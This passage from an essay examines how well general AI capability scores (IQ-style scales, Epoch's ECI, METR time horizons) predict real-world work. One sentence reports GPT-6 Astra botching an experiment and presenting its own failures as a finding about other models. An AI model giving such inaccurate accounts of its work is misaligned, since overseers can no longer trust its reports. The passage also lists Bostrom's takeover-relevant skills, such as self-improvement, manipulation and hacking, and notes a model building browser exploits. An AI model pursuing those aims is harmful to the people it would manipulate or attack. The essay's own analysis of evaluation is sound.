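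The population scale extends higher than IQ but has the same kind of ceiling. A task that only one person in 8 billion can do is at level 9.9 in base 10. If nobody can do a task, p is zero and the formula gives an infinite level, so two problems that no human can solve get the same level even if one is much harder than the other.

Romero and colleagues compare their scales to horsepower, a unit based on horses that now describes far stronger engines. Horsepower works for engines because power can be defined without horses, as the work done, such as lifting a weight, divided by the time it takes. If levels are defined only by the share of people who succeed, level 15 has no definition. A rubric could describe harder and harder tasks without mentioning people, and the bits of C-test ONE are another possible unit. But then the rubric or the bits would define the scale, and the human population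 would only show where people fall on it.

### Below it, and to one side

Animals can't take tests such as PISA because they can't read the questions. The formula could still apply to tasks designed for animals, because p depends only on how people do on a task. For example, a researcher could measure what share of people avoid the error in the cylinder task, where the food sits behind a transparent wall, and use that share to rate the task.

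Tasks that almost everyone can do would get nearly the same rating, at the bottom of the scale. In base 10, a task that 95 percent of people can do is at level 0.02 and one that 99 percent can do is at 0.004. Those small differences would come mostly from the babies and people with severe cognitive decline in the world population. In DeepMind's sample of educated adults, the differences would be even smaller. Toddlers would make a better reference group for such tasks, as in Herrmann's comparison of apes with children aged two and a half.

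An animal's best abilities can also fall outside the human range. A dog can follow a scent trail that no person could follow unaided, and the formula gives that task an infinite level, the same as an unsolvable problem in mathematics.

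## What scores say about achievement in the world

People who ask for a system's level, percentile or IQ usually want to know what the system can achieve. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that they would learn very little from such a number if the system were an AI far above the human range. IQ is informative about people only because we know what it correlates with. For example, people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to do well at school and in a wide range of demanding jobs. Bostrom imagined a future AI with an IQ of 6,455 and wrote that "we would have no idea of what such an AI could actually do."

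IQ has no defined meaning at scores that high, but the argument would apply just as well to an AI that scored 6,455 bits on C-test ONE.

### Bostrom's two reasons

One reason is that the AI might consist of special-purpose programs that solve test questions very well and do little else, as Sanghi and Dowe's Perl program did on a small scale. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes the same problem with legal questions. A model that answers them well may be good at legal reasoning in general, or only at answering questions when the tester supplies the relevant text. Both explanations fit every answer on the test, but they lead to different predictions about whether the model could research a new case. More questions of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right, though a different kind of test might.

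Bostrom's other reason, which would apply even to a perfect test, is that nobody has seen what a system with such a score achieves, so there are no outcomes to compare the score with. Researchers would have to watch such a system at work to learn the outcomes. In 2014 they had no AI systems with both general scores and a record of useful work. Now they have many, so they can check the argument at the level of current AI, though not at the level Bostrom had in mind.

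He accepted that general measures might be quite useful for science and for AI development if researchers overcame the technical difficulties. For his own question, he preferred to list strategically important tasks and ask whether a system had the skills for each:

- improving AI, which would let the system raise its own intelligence;
- strategy, including how to reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents;
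- social manipulation, to recruit people's support;
- hacking, to obtain computing power or money;
- technology research, which could produce weapons or surveillance systems;
- economically productive work, to earn money that buys influence and hardware.

A result on one of these tasks needs much less interpretation than a general score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a test, for about $1,000 each. A security team can act on that without knowing the model's general intelligence. Separate results for each task can also reveal that a system is dangerous in one field and mediocre elsewhere, which an average might hide.

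A system's performance on one task on Bostrom's list is weak evidence of how it would perform on the others, and some of the tasks are hard to test safely or realistically. We also can't use the list to predict what a future system will be able to do. Bostrom used it to reason about hypothetical systems, whose skills he could assume.

### How well IQ predicts job performance

Psychologists have spent about a century comparing people's test scores with what they go on to do. For adults, the most studied outcome is job performance, usually rated by a supervisor. In a 1998 review, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated its correlation with general mental ability at 0.51 for jobs of medium complexity. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the estimate to 0.31.

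Both figures include corrections that raise them above the correlations researchers observe. Supervisors' ratings are unreliable, which weakens any correlation with them. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.24 implies a correlation of 0.24/√0.6 = 0.31 with true performance. Employers also tend to hire high scorers, so employees' scores vary less than applicants' scores. If they spread only two-thirds as widely, the usual correction raises 0.31 to 0.44.

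Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had used the second correction far too freely. Many of the studies tested current employees who had not been hired on the basis of that test, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores. In-Sue Oh and colleagues replied in 2023 that current employees can also be a selected group. The true figure may therefore be somewhat above 0.31, but Sackett's group found only 0.22 when it analysed 113 studies from this century.

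If test scores correlate with job performance at 0.51, the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants will be the better worker about 67 percent of the time. At a correlation of 0.31 this falls to 60 percent, and at 0.22 to 57 percent. Even for people, a general score is a fairly weak guide to how one person will do in one job. It is more useful to an employer who hires hundreds of people, because small advantages add up.

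Higher scores go with greater achievement even among very high scorers. In a long-running American study of teenagers in the top 1 percent on a mathematics test, those with the best scores at 13 later earned more doctorates and patents than the rest. But all this evidence comes from people, who share most of the basic abilities that jobs require and tests don't check.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

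The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is probably the nearest thing to an IQ for language models. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates it from 41 benchmarks. Any one benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index links old and new benchmarks using results from models tested on several of them.

Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit the known results under this formula:

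expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose an older model scores 90 percent on an easy benchmark and 20 percent on a hard one with the same slope. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 on the easy benchmark and 1 to 4 on the hard one, a factor of 36 apart. If a newer model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50 percent, its odds there are 1 to 1. Its odds on the easy benchmark should be 36 times higher, so its expected score is about 97 percent.

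The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius scale. Epoch AI originally set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra has matched it, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

An ECI value predicts how a model will score on each of the component benchmarks. This is useful when a model hasn't taken one of them, but it only predicts a test result from other test results. Even for predicting test results, a single number leaves out some of the differences between models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164.

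### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a unit that is easier to picture, the 50 percent time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model should succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

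chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the model's horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore half an hour.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two-hour figure is badly misleading for a user whose work resembles the tasks it always fails.

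METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with full instructions, and a program can check the answer. The people who set the times had little background knowledge of each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, but very different horizons.

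By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the latest figures second-hand, from The Information: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

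### Where general scores have predicted well

The two measures agree quite closely. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each doubling of a model's 80 percent horizon went with about five more points on the ECI. He criticizes both measures, so he had no reason to exaggerate their agreement. Someone who knew only a model's average over 41 benchmarks could therefore make a decent guess at how long a programming task it could handle.

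METR's trend also passed a fairly demanding test. In 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, perhaps speeding up to every four months in 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By the release of GPT-6 Astra about 17 months later, doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon to about 10 hours, and doubling every four months to about 35 hours. Astra's reported horizon is about a working week, so the faster trend was nearly right over a twentyfold increase. This was a forecast of a score, though, and the newer tasks differ from the ones METR used in 2025.

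Gains in general ability have also carried over to paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The 240 projects were worth an average of $600 each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5 percent to 16.1 percent in eight months. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score, while Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent.

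Most of the freelance projects have little in common with METR's programming tasks, yet the newest models improved at both. General scores reflected this improvement, even though they come from artificial tests. But they gave little idea of how much of the freelance work the models could do. GPT-5 scored 57 percent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI and completed 1.7 percent of the projects.

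Much of the gap probably comes from how clients judge work. Suppose a project has 20 steps and the client rejects it if any step is wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete 12 percent of projects, if its errors are independent. At 95 percent it will complete 36 percent, and at 99 percent it will complete 82 percent. A benchmark that marks each step separately will show steady progress from 90 to 99 percent, while the client sees the model go from failing most projects to completing most of them.

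Predictions are better when the tester knows what each task requires. For instance, Zhou and colleagues rated the demands of each question and could then predict which ones a model would get right, even on kinds of task it had not seen before.

### Scores and usefulness among the best models

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that intelligence-style tests, including ARC, fail to predict how useful a language model is. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their ratings on LMArena, where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Models with higher ARC scores didn't necessarily have higher ratings, nor did they necessarily do better on practical tasks such as answering questions, extracting names from text and writing code.

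This is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Dhar and colleagues describe the correlation as "limited" but base that on charts, and some models will swap places whenever a correlation is below 1. People's preferences also reflect style and tone, so LMArena is an imperfect measure of usefulness. They recommend measuring a model's average performance over a wide range of tasks, and how it changes with task difficulty. That average is another general score, so their argument is mainly against tests of one supposed essence of intelligence, and much less against an index such as the ECI.

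Epoch AI has made a more direct comparison by giving models its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded the results by the standards Epoch AI applies to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were two points apart on the ECI, both met 65 percent of the requirements. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the next models from both companies. They were roughly tied on the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 on the work.

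| Model | ECI | Requirements met in Epoch AI's own work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About 174 | 65% |

If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's model gained about eight points on the ECI but did no better at the work, while Anthropic's gained ten points and did much better. A company choosing between the two newest models could not have told from their ECI values which was better for this kind of work.

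The comparison is also about the hardest possible test of the index. If two models have the same ECI, the index can only predict that they will do equally well, so any difference counts against it. Psychologists have the same difficulty with employees whose test scores hardly vary. The 17-point gap shows how large the index's errors can be, but not how well it separates models 40 points apart. In February, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and every attempt failed. By October, Fable 5.1 was so good at one basic charting task that Epoch AI dropped the task from the test and partly automated it.

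A score of 65 percent still means failure in practice. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back all of those results if an employee had submitted them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their word limits so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's house style.

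Another test of professional work gives the opposite ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite poor results in software engineering. So the 17-point gap doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better at real work in general. Real work varies as much as tests do, so a score that predicts how well a model will do one employer's work may be of little use to another employer.

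Judgement may explain some of the difference. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wants, and reports mostly negative feedback from users. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.

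### Hours on a test and hours at work

OpenAI publishes how often its agents complete its researchers' real tasks without help, which allows a comparison with METR's curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Human time the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If we treat the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and fit METR's formula to each month, the 50 percent horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. It doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. But it is far shorter than GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks, which is a working week.

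On the same calculation, the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are rough, because they extend the curve well below the shortest tasks in the table. Naam, using more of OpenAI's data and adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, also gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI. He gets about nine minutes for Google. He then predicted the horizons from the models' ECI values, and the predictions were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

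Part of that gap may come from how people timed the tasks. Somebody who knows a field well can be up to ten times faster than the people whose times METR used. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know their own code, this could account for a factor of ten and still leave a gap of about a factor of three, much smaller than Naam's headline figure.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work, so no single horizon could predict an agent's success rate on every kind. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35 percent of those that involved launching it, and 25 percent of those that required code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories, from 69 percent for communication to 43 percent for building research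 infrastructure.

### Matching ability profiles to jobs

A single score misses such differences, so a profile of separate abilities should do better. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) developed a method for making and using such profiles in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They chose 18 capabilities that cover memory, control of attention and planning, understanding of objects and space, and social skills. They rated benchmark questions using Zhou and colleagues' method and used the results to profile six AI systems. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was to their work. A system's suitability for a job depends on its strength in the capabilities that matter most for that job.

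Employees don't need to know anything about AI to answer such questions. Their answers stay useful when a new model comes out, because only the model's profile has to change.

To check the profiles, Prunty and colleagues created artificial test-takers with known abilities and confirmed that the method could recover those abilities. This shows that the calculation works, but not that a system with a high suitability score does the job well. They say the scores can't replace a trial in the workplace. The scores also contain no minimum requirements, so a system could rate as suitable while completely lacking something the job needs, just as a system with amnesia can have an AGI score of 90 percent.

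Prunty and colleagues found that employees in different fields gave similar answers about which capabilities mattered, which weakens the case for profiles. If the weights are nearly the same for most jobs, the same systems will rank highest for most of them, and one general score would rank the systems almost as well as profiles would. The differences between jobs may lie in specialised knowledge, which the researchers deliberately left out, or in how much of each capability a job demands, which their questions about importance didn't measure.

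### What else achievement depends on

A model's abilities are only part of what determines the result. A law firm, for example, uses a product that combines a model with a search tool, and a lawyer then checks the output. Reynolds points out that a good benchmark score for the model and a successful trial of the product, even together, are not evidence about the firm's final work unless someone has shown that the results at each step carry over to the next. Sellers of legal research tools advertised that the tools' design kept them from inventing content, but a later study found invented content in the answers to more than 17 percent of queries.

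Help from people can also make a system far more useful than its solo results suggest. An agent that fails often can still save time if people can spot its failures quickly. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks, and researchers have to supervise them closely. Yet when OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep these agents for three months, the median answer was 30 percent. When asked separately about their team's staff, the median answer was 40 percent.

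The benefit to an organisation may be much smaller than the benefit to each worker. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers METR's review of Anthropic's internal data. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). The two figures measure different things and could both be true. If AI makes half of a project 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, which makes it only about 1.8 times faster overall. Unless AI can also help with the other half, it can't make the project more than twice as fast.

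Money also limits what a system can do. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. Few employers could pay that much. Kan and colleagues say many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2, so a better model may make no difference to those tasks.

In hacking, business and war, what someone achieves depends partly on their opponents, and a test without an opponent can't measure this. GLM 5.3 built its attacks on Firefox by studying security updates that had not yet reached users. If every user had received the updates at once, the same skill would have achieved nothing against them. Defenders can also use better AI, so an attacker whose ability doubles may gain nothing if the defender's doubles too.

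For some goals, there is also a limit to how well anyone can do, however intelligent they are. In Legg and Hutter's game with two fair coins, a child who always guesses one head will average 50 cents a round. An AI with an IQ of 6,455 couldn't average more, because the information needed to do better doesn't exist when the player guesses.

### Can we extend the relationship to stronger systems?

For people, we could try extending the straight-line relationship between IQ and job performance to an IQ of 6,455, which is about 424 standard deviations above the mean. A correlation of 0.31 would then predict performance 131 standard deviations above average, and a correlation of 0.51 would predict 216. At an IQ of 130, the two predictions differ only modestly, at 0.6 and 1.0. Neither of the larger figures means anything, because nobody has defined what such performance would consist of, and we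 can't tell from the human data whether the relationship stays straight.

Extending a relationship by one model generation is much more reasonable, but it can still go wrong, because models from two companies at the same point on the scale lead to very different forecasts. Anthropic's model gained ten ECI points, and its score on Epoch AI's work rose by 17 percentage points. If the next one makes the same gains, it will meet 99 percent of the requirements. The results for OpenAI's models suggest that another eight points on the index might again make no difference.

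The relationship between scores and useful work may also drift. Developers improve models by having them practise on problems and rewarding success, which is easiest in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Benchmarks favour the same kinds of problem for the same reason. If models improve faster at checkable tasks than at tasks that need judgement, a formula fitted to older models will overestimate the useful work newer ones can do. METR warned that Anthropic's internal index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures easily checked tasks. Naam finds that the gap between forecasts and real tasks is growing.

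Forecasts could also be too low. In the example with 20 steps, most of the gain in finished projects came between 95 and 99 percent accuracy, so a forecaster who had seen only models below 90 percent would have expected far too little. The share of freelance projects completed rose from 2.5 to 16.1 percent in eight months, which may be an early case of this. Similar jumps could follow in other kinds of work as models pass the standard clients accept.

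Scores get harder to measure as systems improve. METR can pay an expert to spend eight hours on a task, but paying several experts to spend months on each of a hundred tasks is hardly practical. For many of its new long tasks, METR estimates the human time instead. ECI scores for the strongest models depend on whichever benchmarks are still hard, and once models score nearly 100 percent on all of them, the index can't be used to rank those models.

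When models improve in small steps, researchers can deal with this by checking scores against outcomes again for each new model, as Epoch AI did in October and November, and using the results to help predict the next one. This approach stops working if a system is far more capable than the last, or if its developer uses it internally for months before anyone outside can test it. Outsiders would then have, at best, a score and no outcomes to compare it with, which is the situation Bostrom described.
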